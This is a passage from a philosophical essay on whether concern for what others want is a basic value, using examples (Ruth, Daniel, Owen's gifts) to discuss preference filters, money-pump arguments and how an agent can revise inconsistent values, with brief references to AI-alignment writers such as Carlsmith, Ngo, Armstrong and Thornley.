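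Suppose one of the arguments convinces Vera, and she starts helping Daniel. She might now care whether he gets his restaurant, or she might care only about doing what reason requires. Which of these is true depends on which argument convinced her.

Kant imagined a kind man whose own sorrows have left him without feeling for other people, but who still helps them because he believes it is his duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such a man lacks something, since he would feel nothing on hearing of his own children's misfortunes. But having an end doesn't require warm feelings. If Vera accepts the argument from humanity, her duty is to make Daniel's ends her own, and she hasn't fulfilled it until she wants the restaurant to succeed for his sake. By contrast, the universal-law argument only rules out maxims that she can't will for everyone, and she could follow it just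 to keep her own will consistent, without caring what happens to the people she helps.

Someone convinced by Nagel's argument should care about the other person. She buys the coat because January will be cold, not in order to be prudent, and she should likewise help Daniel because he is in pain. On Nagel's later view, however, this gives her a reason to relieve Daniel's pain but not to help with his restaurant. On Korsgaard's argument, Vera should care about Daniel first and about the restaurant because it is his, which is very close to what Ruth already does.

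Hare's argument fits least well. The preferences it gives Vera are about what should happen to *her* in situations that will never arise, and they affect how she treats the real Daniel only because using the word "ought" commits her to a single verdict. If that is all that moves her, she cares about using moral language consistently. The Humean helper cares about Daniel directly, not because of an argument, so if her feelings fade as the kind man's did, she has no proof that she should still help him.

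People's motives can also change after an argument has persuaded them. Suppose a friend shows Vera a mistake in the proof the night before she is due to help carry the stove. If she stays at home, she was only complying with reason. But if she is annoyed about the proof and still turns up, the argument first led her to care, as the late bedtimes did for Ruth, and she now cares without it.

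## Harmful and pointless goals, and whether excluding them reveals a deeper value

So far, nearly everything Daniel has wanted has been harmless. Suppose he also wants the landlord who turned down his first lease to go bankrupt, and wants it as much as he wants the restaurant. Ruth gives the restaurant a good deal of weight, but she gives the bankruptcy none and won't help bring it about.

Someone who doubts that want-regarding concern is basic can build an argument on this. Since Daniel wants both things, his wanting them can't explain why Ruth treats them differently. The explanation must be something else, perhaps that one would ruin somebody and the other is worth having. Once we know what it is, we may not need to mention Daniel's wants at all. If Ruth helps with exactly those goals that do people good, the simplest account of her is that she values people's good and treats their wants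 as evidence of it. We can call this the *filter objection*, on which the value a person really holds is whatever separates the goals that count from those that don't. Almost nobody gives weight to every goal that others have, so the objection applies to nearly everyone who claims to care what others want.

Preference utilitarians have a similar problem. Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, says that they have a well-known difficulty specifying which preferences to exclude. Sobel finds little help in the literature with deciding which preferences to exclude or explaining why the rest should get special moral attention.

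### The sadist's wish

Suppose Colin wants a certain stranger to be in pain. An agent who gave weight to every want could still refuse to help him, because the stranger's wish not to be hurt is stronger. But her wish could be outweighed if enough people shared Colin's. If hers had a strength of 50, and a hundred people shared Colin's wish with a strength of 1 each, the agent would favor hurting her. Most people think Colin's wish should have no weight at all, not just less weight than the stranger's.

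The economist John Harsanyi agreed, although he was a utilitarian who held that a person's own preferences ultimately determine what is good for that person. In a paper that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he excludes "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" from the preferences that society should add up. He argues that our obligations to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill towards Colin could oblige anyone to help him hurt somebody else. Harsanyi still counts Colin as a member of the moral community but excludes the hostile part of his personality from it.

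In their introduction to the volume, Sen and Williams point out that a preference can't count as antisocial just because satisfying it would frustrate someone else, since that happens in any competition. Nor is it enough that the preference is aimed against other people's preferences, since that is true of many moral attitudes, including Harsanyi's own objection to envy. They conclude that Harsanyi is making a moral judgement, which no purely formal rule could capture. Harsanyi more or less concedes this in a note, where he says that a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate would be a major step forward.

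This is weaker evidence for the filter objection than it looks. Harsanyi says openly that goodwill lies underneath, but he also takes a person's good to depend on her own informed preferences. On his theory, then, wishing the stranger well is largely wishing that she gets what she wants, and she wants not to be hurt. Concern for her wants is enough to explain why one would oppose Colin.

It is hard to find out what weight Colin's wish would have by itself. J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian who disagreed with Harsanyi about sadism, imagined a universe whose only conscious being is delighted because he falsely believes that others are in agony. Smart thought this universe better than one in which the being was sad. But that being has only the pleasure of thinking that his wish has come true, whereas Colin wants real pain, which requires a victim. The closest we can come to removing the victim's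 objection is to suppose that Colin finds someone who enjoys being hurt. Many people will then lose most of their own objection, which suggests that they were objecting on behalf of an unwilling victim, though others will still find the wish repellent.

Concern for the stranger's wants doesn't yet explain why Colin's wish should drop out altogether, however many people share it.

### Wants about other people's lives

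The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a more formal filter in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished *personal* preferences, which are about one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from *external* preferences, which are about how much of them other people should have. If a government counts a bigot's wish that some group should have less, that group's share depends partly on what others think of it. Dworkin thought this was incompatible with treating people as equals, as utilitarianism is supposed to do, so only personal preferences should count. Sen and Williams give a milder example. Mr A doesn't want to read a certain book, but he strongly wants Ms B not to read it. What she reads is her business, so his wish may deserve little weight however strong it is.

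Dworkin's filter removes Colin's wish without anybody having to judge how bad sadism is. But Dworkin also excluded altruistic preferences, because they give extra weight to people whom others happen to love, so Ruth's wish that Daniel get his restaurant would not count either. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng likewise argues that social evaluation should ignore people's concern for one another's welfare, whether altruistic or malicious.

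That may be right for a government adding up preferences, since it already counts Daniel's own wish for a restaurant, but it would be an odd rule for a friend. A dying man who asks you to see that his daughter gets his piano is expressing an external preference, and you would hardly disregard it because it concerns her rather than him. Rønnow-Rasmussen uses "external" more widely, for any preference about something other than one's own experiences. His example is wanting one's daughters to be happy whether or not one will ever know. He suspects that many of our preferences are external in this sense, and that we are especially unwilling to give them up.

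Fairness is one candidate for the deeper value behind Dworkin's filter. It explains how to combine different people's wants but gives no reason to satisfy any of them, since a government that ignored everyone's wants would still be treating people alike.

### A monument and a decent diet

Harmless wants can also get less weight than the people who have them would like. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, calls a standard for comparing people's claims *subjective* if it depends only on their preferences, and *objective* otherwise. If a man would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god, then by a subjective standard his claim to help with the monument is at least as strong as his claim to help with getting food. Scanlon thinks the claim to help with the monument is weaker, because the strength of a stranger's claim on us depends on what the help is for.

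If so, someone might say that what we really value is meeting urgent needs. Scanlon is more cautious. He thinks we do seem to use an objective standard, but that the reasons for using one are inconclusive and possibly circular. The reasoning would be circular if, for example, we called the need for food urgent because people ought to help meet it, and then said they ought to help because the need is urgent.

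Bruenig (2013), in *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*, discusses the passage as part of a debate about whether to give people cash or goods, and thinks Scanlon is very wrong. Giving the man cash has some merit. Suppose a week's food and a block of stone each cost £50. Scanlon's point implies that the man can't claim £500 from us just because he longs for ten blocks for his monument. But if we decide that his hunger entitles him to £50, it doesn't follow that we must give it to him as groceries. We could set the amount by how urgent his need is and let him choose what to buy, much as Sobel's autonomy principle lets people direct their weight without increasing it. This works less well if he comes back the following week with one block laid, hungrier than before. We would then be paying for the monument because he was hungry, and a donor might reasonably start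 giving him food instead.

Scanlon is also writing about what a stranger can claim. Nobody owes Daniel a freshly painted dining room, and Ruth's reason for painting it isn't that he could demand it. Urgency might determine what people owe one another but not what they may care about.

We can test whether urgency is the only reason to help the man by considering a case without it. Suppose he is now well fed and needs somebody to steady a rope for two minutes while he lowers a stone. A passer-by who doesn't share his religion may well stop and hold it. Politeness could explain some of this, and so could the man's pleasure in getting the stone into place. But if asked why she is holding the rope, she would naturally answer that he is trying to build something. She wouldn't stop to help if he had abandoned the monument, though nothing urgent depends on it in either case. The importance of food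 seems to be a reason to put it first, but not the only reason to help people with what they are doing.

### Paperclips and the worth of what people want

In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a sect that arose in the sixties, whose members are kind, cooperative and meticulous about obeying the law. What they mainly want to do with their money is make paperclips. They stack the boxes neatly in their backyards, and the richer ones own warehouses. (The essay is about how to treat AI systems whose values differ from ours. "Clippy" is an imaginary AI that would turn everything, including people, into paperclips.)

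The hobbyists' wish passes Harsanyi's filter because it isn't hostile, and Dworkin's because it isn't about what other people should have. If anything is wrong with the wish, it is that having so many paperclips seems pointless.

In *Engaging Reason* (1999), Joseph Raz argues that reasons come from the worth of what we want, not from our wanting it. On his view, people normally want things because they see something good in them, and if they are mistaken, the want gives them no reason to carry on. A case from the philosopher Warren Quinn makes this view attractive. A man has an urge to turn on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear anything. It is hard to believe that the urge gives him a reason to turn them on, and harder to believe that it gives anyone else a reason to help.

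Sen and Williams say something similar about choice. "Whatever is most valuable" is a sensible answer to the question of what to choose, but "whatever I would choose" is an uninformative answer to the question of what is most valuable. On this view, Ruth has her reasons the wrong way round when she says she is helping because Daniel wants a restaurant. She should say that a restaurant is a good thing to have.

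But suppose two worthwhile options differ only in that someone wants one of them. Years from now, Daniel has sold the restaurant and emigrated for good, and Ruth is choosing between a lime tree and a plane tree to plant outside it. They would be equally handsome and cost the same. Daniel hasn't asked her for anything and will never learn which she planted, but she knows he would like it to be a lime. Ruth seems to have a reason to plant the lime.

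Raz thinks that reasons often leave a choice open, and that a person can then simply choose. That explains how Daniel could settle on limes, but not why his preference should matter to Ruth, who could just as easily choose the plane tree. Raz has a better reply in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he holds that a person's well-being depends largely on success in worthwhile goals that he has made his own. If the lime has become one of Daniel's goals, planting it might benefit him in a way that planting the plane tree would not. Alternatively, Ruth might value Daniel's ability to choose. Sen and Williams distinguish this from treating a thing as valuable because somebody chose it.

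Either way, what Daniel wants affects what Ruth has reason to do. His preference is more than a tie-breaker, since Ruth could still sensibly plant the lime even if the plane had slightly better autumn colour. The dispute is then whether a goal must be worthwhile before wanting it can have this effect.

The paperclip hobby may pass Raz's test. Korsgaard would ask the hobbyists what they see in paperclips, as she would ask a stamp collector. One of them might mention the exactness of the bends or the pleasure of seeing ten thousand identical things in a row, whereas the man with the radios has no such answer.

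### A condition is not the same as a ground

The proposed filters disagree about the three cases.

| Filter | Someone else's pain | The monument | Paperclips as a hobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi: no antisocial preferences | No weight | Full weight | Full weight |
| Dworkin: no preferences about what others should have | No weight | Full weight | Full weight |
| Scanlon: weight according to urgency | Little or none | Less than food | Little |
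| Raz: only the worth of the thing wanted | No weight | Depends on its worth | Little or none, unless there is something good in it |

Many people would say that Colin's wish counts for nothing, and that the monument and the paperclips count for something, though less than food. Harsanyi's and Dworkin's filters give the monument too much weight to fit this view, and Raz's may give the paperclips too little. Urgency comes closest, but it discounts Colin's wish for someone to suffer because the wish isn't urgent, which is the wrong reason.

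There probably isn't one deeper value that determines which goals count. A defender of the filter objection can say that there are several. But a square meal, a monument to somebody else's god and a garage full of paperclips have little in common except that somebody wants them. If each mattered because of a different value, it would be something of a coincidence that they so often stop mattering when the person stops wanting them.

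Jonathan Dancy's work on reasons offers another account of what the filters do. In one of his examples, I borrow a book from you, which would normally give me a reason to return it to you, but then I discover that you stole it from a library. He thinks that I now have no reason at all to return it to you, rather than a reason outweighed by the library's claim. Yet in the ordinary case, my reason for returning a book is simply that I borrowed it. The absence of theft is a condition that lets the loan count as a reason, not part of the reason itself. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Dancy adds that some circumstances strengthen or weaken a reason without being reasons themselves.

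Daniel's wanting something could be Ruth's reason in the same way. It would stop being a reason if he wanted somebody's ruin, and it would be a weaker reason if he wanted something trivial. This would explain why Colin's wish doesn't count at all, rather than being outweighed, since a hundred wishes with no weight still have no weight together. In later work that Tanyi discusses, Scanlon makes the related claim that practical thinking is not just a matter of balancing desires by their strength. For example, an examiner who learns that a candidate is desperate to pass disregards the desperation instead of weighing it against the wrong answers.

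Reasons can weaken by degrees. Sen and Williams consider the view that being desired is only an "admission condition", so that a thing must be desired to have any value, but something else determines how much it has. They point out that such a thing could be highly valuable as long as somebody wanted it slightly, and worthless once nobody did. A rule that gave Daniel's goals full weight until they did the slightest harm, and none after that, would have the same fault. His restaurant will take some customers from the café across the road, but Ruth doesn't drop the whole project because of that. She can let harm weaken her reason, and refuse to give a goal any weight only when harm is its purpose.

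The critic will ask why harm should have this effect. Presumably it does because Ruth also cares about people other than Daniel, and this other value limits what she will do for him. But one value can limit another without being its source. For example, a man who plays poker because he loves the game may stop when he realises that his opponent is betting the rent. He stops out of concern for his opponent, although that concern wasn't his reason for playing.

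To test whether a filter is only a condition on someone's concern or reveals a deeper value, we can keep everything the filter selects for and remove the want. Suppose that Daniel loses interest in the restaurant for reasons of his own, although it would still be harmless, worthwhile and good for him. If Ruth drops the project and asks what he would like to do instead, her concern was based on his wants. If she keeps pressing him to open it, the filter objection was right about her. The objection may well be right about some people, perhaps including the donors who gave a smoker nicotine patches without asking what he wanted. But someone who passes the test has a conditional terminal value, and her refusal to help with cruelty doesn't show otherwise.

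### Carlsmith's middle position

Carlsmith accepts that one should give other people's preferences some intrinsic weight. If aliens would rather we didn't kill them, that is in itself a reason not to, though other reasons might outweigh it. He rejects the extreme view that an agent should act only on the sum of everyone's preferences, partly because of what it implies about sadists, but he says the view still has some appeal.

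In his view, much of what we owe to people with different values is respect for their boundaries. Some things, such as a person's body, home and property, are treated as that person's to control. A *meddling preference* is a preference about what somebody else does with the things that are theirs to control. Maria collects stamps and Jim watches trashy television in a drunken haze, and a liberal doesn't interfere with either. This resembles Dworkin's filter, but here people mostly set aside their own distaste for what others want. Ruth may think the paperclips are a waste of wire and still not use her power to stop anyone from making them.

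Together, the two parts deal well with the hobbyists. The hobbyists may make all the paperclips they like with their own resources, and Carlsmith thinks that we should also help those who differ from us, on their own terms, when doing so takes little from us. Ruth might help a neighbour carry his boxes in from the rain, but she wouldn't remortgage her house to buy him a warehouse. Both parts are necessary, because someone can respect everybody's boundaries, as Vera does, and never help a neighbour with his boxes.

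The sadist gets neither help nor protection. Carlsmith thinks that preventing serious harm can justify crossing a boundary, often because the person inside it is violating someone else's boundary. For example, nobody may torture a child, even in the privacy of his own home. This principle rules out Colin's plans for the stranger because of what they would do to her, so there is no need to judge the worth of his wish.

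The monument is a harder case. Boundaries imply that the man may spend his own food money on stone, but they don't determine how much anyone else should give him. Carlsmith leaves open a similar question, whether a government could tax rich paperclip makers to help people who would rather have staples. We would still need something like Scanlon's urgency to decide how much help each person gets.

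Carlsmith also admits that we probably have to draw on specific human values to decide where the boundaries go and which goals to exclude. This partly supports the filter objection, because it means that concern for what others want doesn't set its own limits. But using other values to limit the concern doesn't make it a means to those values. Carlsmith says in a note that he means the ethic of respecting other people's backyards "in a terminal-values sense", and not only as a good strategy.

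Carlsmith then imagines that the hobbyists, through honest trade and hard work, come to control most of the resources that humanity will ever reach. Everyone else keeps a secure and very large territory, and nearly all the rest of the universe becomes paperclips. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but more like losing a race to settle empty land than being invaded. The hobbyists haven't crossed any boundaries, so respect for boundaries gives him no grounds for complaint, and the weight he gives their preferences counts in favour of the paperclips. He objects because he also wants the universe to contain joy, beauty and love. If the hobbyists asked him to help turn the next galaxy into paperclips, their preferences would give him a reason to help, but his wish for joy, beauty and love would give him a much stronger reason to refuse, and neither value is a means to the other.

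## How an agent with inconsistent values can revise them

Carlsmith's two values conflict over the paperclip galaxy, but one is so much stronger that he can decide without a general rule. Ruth cares both whether people get what they want and whether their lives go well, and her conflicts are often more evenly balanced. When these values conflict, she needs some way to combine them, and she can reach inconsistent verdicts even by following a rule that sounds considerate.

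### Three gifts

Ruth is buying a birthday voucher for her friend Owen. He loves coffee, although it keeps him awake, and he has a bad back that he prefers not to think about. She gives each of three possible gifts a score out of 10.

| Gift | How much Owen wants it | How much it would benefit him |
|---|---|---|
| A: an espresso machine | 9 | 2 |
| C: a season ticket to the swimming pool | 5 | 7 |
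| B: a course of physiotherapy | 1 | 8 |

Her rule is to follow Owen's wants unless that costs him more than 5 points of benefit. She compares the gifts in pairs:

- **A or C?** Owen wants A more. Choosing it costs 5 points of benefit, which is just within the limit, so she picks A.
- **C or B?** Owen wants C more. Choosing it costs 1 point, so she picks C.
- **B or A?** Owen wants A more, but choosing it costs 6 points, so she picks B.

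Ruth therefore prefers A to C, C to B, and B to A. She can't rank the gifts, and whichever one she buys, she would rather have bought another. Her values lack *coherence*, meaning that they can't all guide choice together without cycles or conflicting verdicts. The limit causes the problem because the rule ignores losses of 5 points and 1 point separately, but not combined.

She could apply the rule to all three gifts at once. The espresso machine is 6 points worse for Owen than physiotherapy, so she would rule it out and buy the season ticket, which he prefers to physiotherapy. But if the physiotherapist stopped selling vouchers, she would switch to the espresso machine. Her choice between two gifts would depend on a third that she wasn't going to buy, as it did under the Borda rule.

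### Paying to end up where she started

Suppose Ruth has already bought the voucher for the espresso machine (A), and the shop charges £2 for an exchange. She thinks a better present is worth £2, so she pays to exchange A for B, then B for C, then C for A. She now has the voucher she started with and is £6 poorer, and under her rule she should make the same exchanges again. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

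Making a plan isn't enough to solve her problem. She might compare all three gifts, choose the season ticket (C) and plan to stop there. But once she has it, the only remaining choice is between C and A, and under her rule she chooses A.

Ruth can avoid this loss by looking further ahead, as the philosopher Johan Gustafsson concedes in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). If she knows all three offers in advance, she can see that she would accept the last one, so accepting the second would leave her with A and less money. She would rather keep B, so she makes one exchange and stops.

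Gustafsson therefore changes the offers. Ruth again starts with A, but now the shop first offers to leave her alone for £2. If she refuses, it will offer to exchange A for C free of charge. If she refuses that too, it will offer to exchange A for B, also free. She reasons backwards:

1. She would accept the last offer, because she prefers B to A.
2. The middle offer is therefore really a choice between C and B, and she would take C.
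3. The first offer is therefore really a choice between C and keeping A for £2. She prefers A even at that price, so she pays.

She could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. She pays because she correctly predicts what her own preferences would make her do.

Gustafsson holds that preferences are irrational everywhere if, in even one possible situation, they would force someone to pay knowingly for what she could have kept for free. In his view, it doesn't matter that few people will ever visit a shop like this, because whether Ruth is rational shouldn't depend on where she happens to shop.

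Ruth could reply that she has no cycle, because giving Owen the espresso machine instead of physiotherapy neglects his health, while giving it to him instead of a season ticket doesn't. On this view, these are two different outcomes. Gustafsson answers that if any difference can make two outcomes distinct, no series of choices will count as inconsistent, so he allows only differences that it is rational to care about. Neglect of a friend's health may well be such a difference, but Ruth would still have to explain why a loss of 6 points is neglect and a loss of 5 isn't.

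### Three repairs that disagree

Ruth can get rid of the cycle in several ways. She could treat Owen's wants only as evidence of what would benefit him and, since she has already scored the benefits, go by those scores. She could treat his wants as basic and go by them alone. Or she could give wants and benefit equal weight and add them up.

| Repair | A | C | B | Best gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
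| Wants only as evidence of benefit | 2 | 7 | 8 | B |
| Wants as basic | 9 | 5 | 1 | A |
| Equal weights | 11 | 12 | 9 | C |

Each repair gives a coherent ranking but puts a different gift first, so coherence alone doesn't determine which repair she should make.

The first repair also turns Ruth's terminal concern for what Owen wants into a derived one. She no longer cares about his wants as an end, but only as evidence of what would do him good, so they make no difference to her when she already knows what that is. The second repair drops her separate concern for his welfare, which now matters to her only as far as he wants to be well. She keeps both concerns as ends only if the weights are made equal.

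Equal weights are only one possible compromise. If *w* is the share of the weight that Ruth gives to wants, the gifts score:

A: 2 + 7w

C: 7 − 2w

B: 8 − 7w

Physiotherapy comes first if *w* is below 0.2, and the espresso machine comes first if *w* is above about 0.56. The season ticket comes first in between, so Ruth can choose it without knowing the exact weight.

The repairs also differ in how many of Ruth's original judgements they keep. No ranking can keep all three judgements in a cycle, but some keep two. Treating wants as basic keeps A over C and C over B. Equal weights keep only C over B, and treating wants as evidence keeps only B over A. If Ruth counts benefit double, C scores 19, B 17 and A 13, which overturns only her preference for A over C. This was her closest decision because the loss was exactly at her limit.

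### Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

Counting lost judgements is a crude version of the method Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*. The agent starts from considered judgements, which are those it makes calmly and with nothing to gain from the answer, and looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, the agent revises whichever seems less secure, and continues until the principles and judgements agree.

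Ruth might be sure that physiotherapy is a better present than the espresso machine, but much less sure how the espresso machine compares with the season ticket. She would then give up her preference for A over C. The smallest change to her rule that does this is to lower the limit from 5 points to 4. But the cycle would return if she found another gift that Owen wanted as much as the espresso machine, with a benefit of 3. Counting benefit double gives the same ranking of the three gifts and can't produce a cycle with any others. So she has a reason to change the form of the rule, not only the number in it.

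In 1979 Norman Daniels distinguished this *narrow* equilibrium from a *wide* one, which also includes background theories, for example about what a person is or what morality is for. Ruth might ask what it is to care for a friend. Darwall's account supports giving more weight to benefit, and Ebels-Duggan's account of love as sharing ends supports giving more weight to wants. These theories rest on more than Ruth's opinions about birthday presents, so they can correct those opinions as well as make them consistent.

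Richard Brandt objected that making judgements agree doesn't make them credible if they weren't credible to begin with. A man who has always thought he knows what is best for his friends could make his judgements agree and still give their wants no weight. Wide equilibrium partly answers this objection, because he would have to consider theories that treat his friends' choices as important. But he would assess those theories with the outlook he already has, so he might reject them and keep his prejudice.

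Ruth's difficulty resembles one that Henry Sidgwick found in ethics as a whole. *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (2014) requires a coherent moral theory to cover its subject without gaps or inconsistencies. It describes Sidgwick's conclusion that utilitarianism and rational egoism are each coherent but practical reason is not, because no higher principle decides between them. Ruth could rank the three gifts by Owen's wants alone or by their benefits alone. She gets into trouble because she cares about both and has no higher principle to decide between them.

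### Looking for one value behind several

Michael Smith's method is to look for something higher. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he holds that what we have reason to do depends on what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. Part of becoming fully rational is making our desires more unified. We take our particular desires and ask whether some more general desire would explain and justify them. If so, we have reason to acquire it, and particular desires that don't fit may then disappear. (Smith is among those who expect that everyone who did this would end up with the same desires.)

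Suppose Ruth wants Owen to have good coffee, Daniel to have his restaurant and her mother to have the gloomy curtains she has chosen. A general desire that people get what they want would unify these. But Ruth also wants Owen to see a physiotherapist, and a general desire that people's lives go well might cover most of the list. Considerations of unity seem to count against giving wanting and benefit equal weight, because nothing explains why a point of one should be worth exactly a point of the other. They don't help her choose between the other two repairs, since both leave her with a single value.

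Hills (2008) argues in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?* that rational deliberation doesn't have to make our desires systematically justifiable. That seems right about desires that don't conflict. A man who likes jazz, cricket and rhubarb would be no more rational if he found one desire underlying all three. Ruth's two concerns do conflict, so she needs a way to settle the conflict, but she doesn't need a single value from which both concerns follow.

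Richard Ngo, who writes about AI safety, describes a similar process that may simply happen to an agent. In *Value systematization* (2023), he defines it as learning to represent one's old values as special cases of simpler values with a broader scope. He compares this to physics, where Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. An agent revising its values balances simplicity against *conservatism* (keeping the values and goals it already has), much as a scientist balances simplicity against fit with the data.

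Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with one concern for welfare, but only at the cost of conclusions that most people reject. The process can also change a value's role. Someone who begins by valuing honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever it is useful. Ruth's first repair has the same structure, with Owen's wants in place of honesty. (Ngo's worry is that AI systems might lose good values in this way.)

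A reader of Ngo's post asked why anyone would make such a change. If you care about three things for their own sake and discover a simpler value that would lead you to the same actions, you have found a useful shortcut, but no reason to stop caring about the three things. Similarly, if you want a particular gear in a machine to turn once a minute, you will still want that after you learn what the whole machine does.

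Ngo replied that the old values are often too vague to preserve. Before Darwin, people had a rough idea that animals were well suited to their surroundings, and his theory changed what they meant by it. Likewise, two moral rules may not determine what to do when they conflict, but a simpler value behind them would.

Each of them seems right about part of Ruth's problem. When Owen wants something that is also good for him, her two concerns don't conflict, so she has no reason to replace either. When they do conflict, her present rule fails and she has to add something. But an exchange rate between wants and benefit would be enough, and she could add that without giving up either concern.

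Ngo also points out that people rarely systematize their tastes in food, and that values can become narrower as well as broader. A person who cares about friendship in general may gradually come to care mainly about a few friends. Broadening and narrowing can work together. If an agent brings all but one of its values under a single heading, the remaining one looks disproportionately complicated, and the agent may drop it for simplicity, however much it had mattered.

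### Revising without reducing

Henry Richardson's *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) offers a way to resolve conflicts between ends by making the ends more specific. Ends are usually vague, and we can add when, where, how or for whom we pursue them. This doesn't require weighing the ends or deriving one from another. Richardson thinks we can reason about final ends in this way, not just about the means to them.

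Ruth has been treating "that Owen gets what he wants" and "that Owen's life goes well" as ends that apply to everything she does for him. She might instead limit each end to certain occasions. She could decide that a birthday present should be something the person wants, and that she will help with a friend's health in other ways, such as driving him to appointments. She then buys the espresso machine, and on Monday she asks Owen whether he has seen anyone about his back. Unlike the second repair, this one doesn't make wants count for everything.

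An agent can specify an awkward end so narrowly that almost nothing is left of it. If Ruth decided to care about what Owen wants only on February 29, she would avoid any conflict but would hardly care about what he wants at all. Richardson's test is whether the more specific ends fit together and support one another better than before. Ruth can explain why she should go by what people want on their birthdays, since a present is supposed to please the person who gets it, but she could give no such explanation for choosing February 29.

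Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI safety, proposed a more mechanical method that keeps many values and adds them up. It starts from *partial preferences*, which compare two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or being poor. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, the method next sorts these into levels, with preferences about preferences above ordinary ones. It then works from the top down, letting each level change how the levels below it are combined, to produce a single function that ranks whole histories of the world.

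Suppose Ruth's ordinary preferences start with equal weights, so the season ticket wins 12 to 11. She also wishes she were less bossy. If that wish increases the weight of Owen's wants by half, the espresso machine wins 15.5 to 14.5. If she instead wishes she took her friends' health more seriously, and that wish increases the weight of benefit by half, the season ticket wins with 15.5, against 13 for physiotherapy and 12 for the espresso machine.

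Armstrong wants a single utility function because he thinks such functions tend to be more stable when an agent can modify itself, not because they are elegant. He warns against sacrificing real preferences to make the result neater. A wish about one's other wishes doesn't automatically take priority over them. For example, a vague wish to be consistent need not override a strong love for a particular person.

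His method still leaves many choices open, including how to set the starting weights, and he hopes these choices won't matter much. The gift example gives some support for this. Small changes in the weights can move Ruth from the season ticket to the espresso machine, but only when the two have nearly equal scores, so she loses little by her own standards whichever she buys. The method is less reassuring when people disagree about whether a concern should have any weight at all, which is how the first and second repairs differ.

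### Whether she has to revise at all

All these methods assume that Ruth should remove the cycle, but some philosophers doubt that we have reason to seek coherence. In *Why be rational?*, Kolodny (2005) argues that there is no general reason to comply with the requirements of rationality. One of his arguments is that such a reason would let people create reasons out of nothing. Suppose rationality requires Ruth to do whatever she believes she has most reason to do, and she wrongly believes she has most reason to buy Owen cigars. If she had a reason to comply with the requirement, her mistake would give her a reason to buy the cigars.

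On Kolodny's view, the pressure we feel to be rational comes from our beliefs about reasons. When someone tells Ruth that she is being irrational, they are pointing out that she herself believes she has a reason to do something else. In *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?* (2008), he calls it a myth that there are requirements just to have formally coherent beliefs and intentions.

Even if he is right, Ruth should probably revise. If Owen's wants and welfare give her most reason to choose A over C and C over B, they presumably don't also give her most reason to choose B over A, so at least one of her judgements is mistaken. (A few philosophers, such as Larry Temkin, think that "better than" can itself form a cycle.) But if he is right, she should look for the mistake by thinking about Owen's sleep, his back and how much he would enjoy the coffee, not about how to make her preferences neat. This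 counts against choosing a repair just because it is simple.

Still, she learned that there was a mistake to find by noticing the cycle. In *Coherence, First-Personal Deliberation, and Crossword Puzzles*, Daoust (2023) discusses Kolodny's claim that coherence has no place in good deliberation and Alex Worsnip's 2021 reply. Worsnip holds that we can use coherence to rule out combinations of attitudes while we deliberate, even if it gives us no reason to adopt any particular one of them.

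In *What is (In)coherence?*, Worsnip also proposes an account of what makes attitudes incoherent. On this account, attitudes are incoherent if part of what it is to have them is being disposed to give at least one up when you see with full clarity that you have them all. Ruth may keep her cyclic preferences for years if she only ever compares two gifts at a time. If she writes the three verdicts on one sheet, she will probably feel that she has to give one up. Someone who looked at the sheet and felt no such pressure might not really have those three preferences. The account describes how people with such attitudes tend to respond, so a critic can still ask whether they have good reason to respond that way.

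Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, reject the common assumption that attitudes are coherent whenever they aren't incoherent. They think coherent attitudes must also support one another. A random collection of unrelated attitudes may contain no conflict, but it lacks this support. Suppose Ruth removes the cycle by tossing a coin to decide which judgement to drop. Her preferences will then be consistent, but nothing will support the new ranking. If she instead drops her preference for A over C because she has thought about how badly Owen sleeps, her ranking and her beliefs about him will support each other.

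### Leaving the gifts unranked

Ruth might also decide that she was wrong to put wants and benefit on one scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that representing what people value by a single number neglects the possibility that some values are *incommensurable*, with no common measure. If wants and benefit are like this, Ruth should prefer one gift to another only when it is better in some respect and no worse in any other. None of her three gifts is better than another in this way, so she would have no preference between any two.

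Economists call Ruth's preferences between the espresso machine and physiotherapy *incomplete*, which is different from finding the two equally good. If she were indifferent, a £2 discount on one would be enough to make her prefer it, but the discount makes no difference to her.

Incomplete preferences seem open to a money pump too. Ruth has A, and the shop offers to swap it for B for free. She doesn't prefer A to B, so she might accept. The shop then offers her A back for £2. She doesn't prefer keeping B to paying £2 for A, so she might accept again, and she would have paid £2 for something she had at the start.

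Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes a policy that prevents this, under which an agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Ruth, having given up A, won't take A with a £2 fee, and she can keep B without acting against any preference. Thornley argues against the claim, common in AI safety, that advanced AI systems must act as though they were maximising a single score because otherwise others could exploit them.

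Gustafsson's book already contains an objection to such policies. It assumes that a choice should depend only on the options still available, and once Ruth has B, the chance to keep A for nothing has gone. With that assumption, Gustafsson constructs a pump in which incomplete preferences force her to pay. She starts with A, and the shop makes up to four offers, stopping when she accepts one:

1. Keep A and pay £2.
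2. Keep A and pay £4.
3. Exchange A for B without charge.
4. Exchange A for B and pay £2.

She might accept the fourth offer, so the cautious choice is to accept the third, which gets her B without a fee. At the second offer, she is then choosing between A for £4 and B, and she might choose either. If she refuses the first offer, she could end up paying £4 for A, and she couldn't end up with anything she prefers to A for £2. So she pays the £2, though she could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

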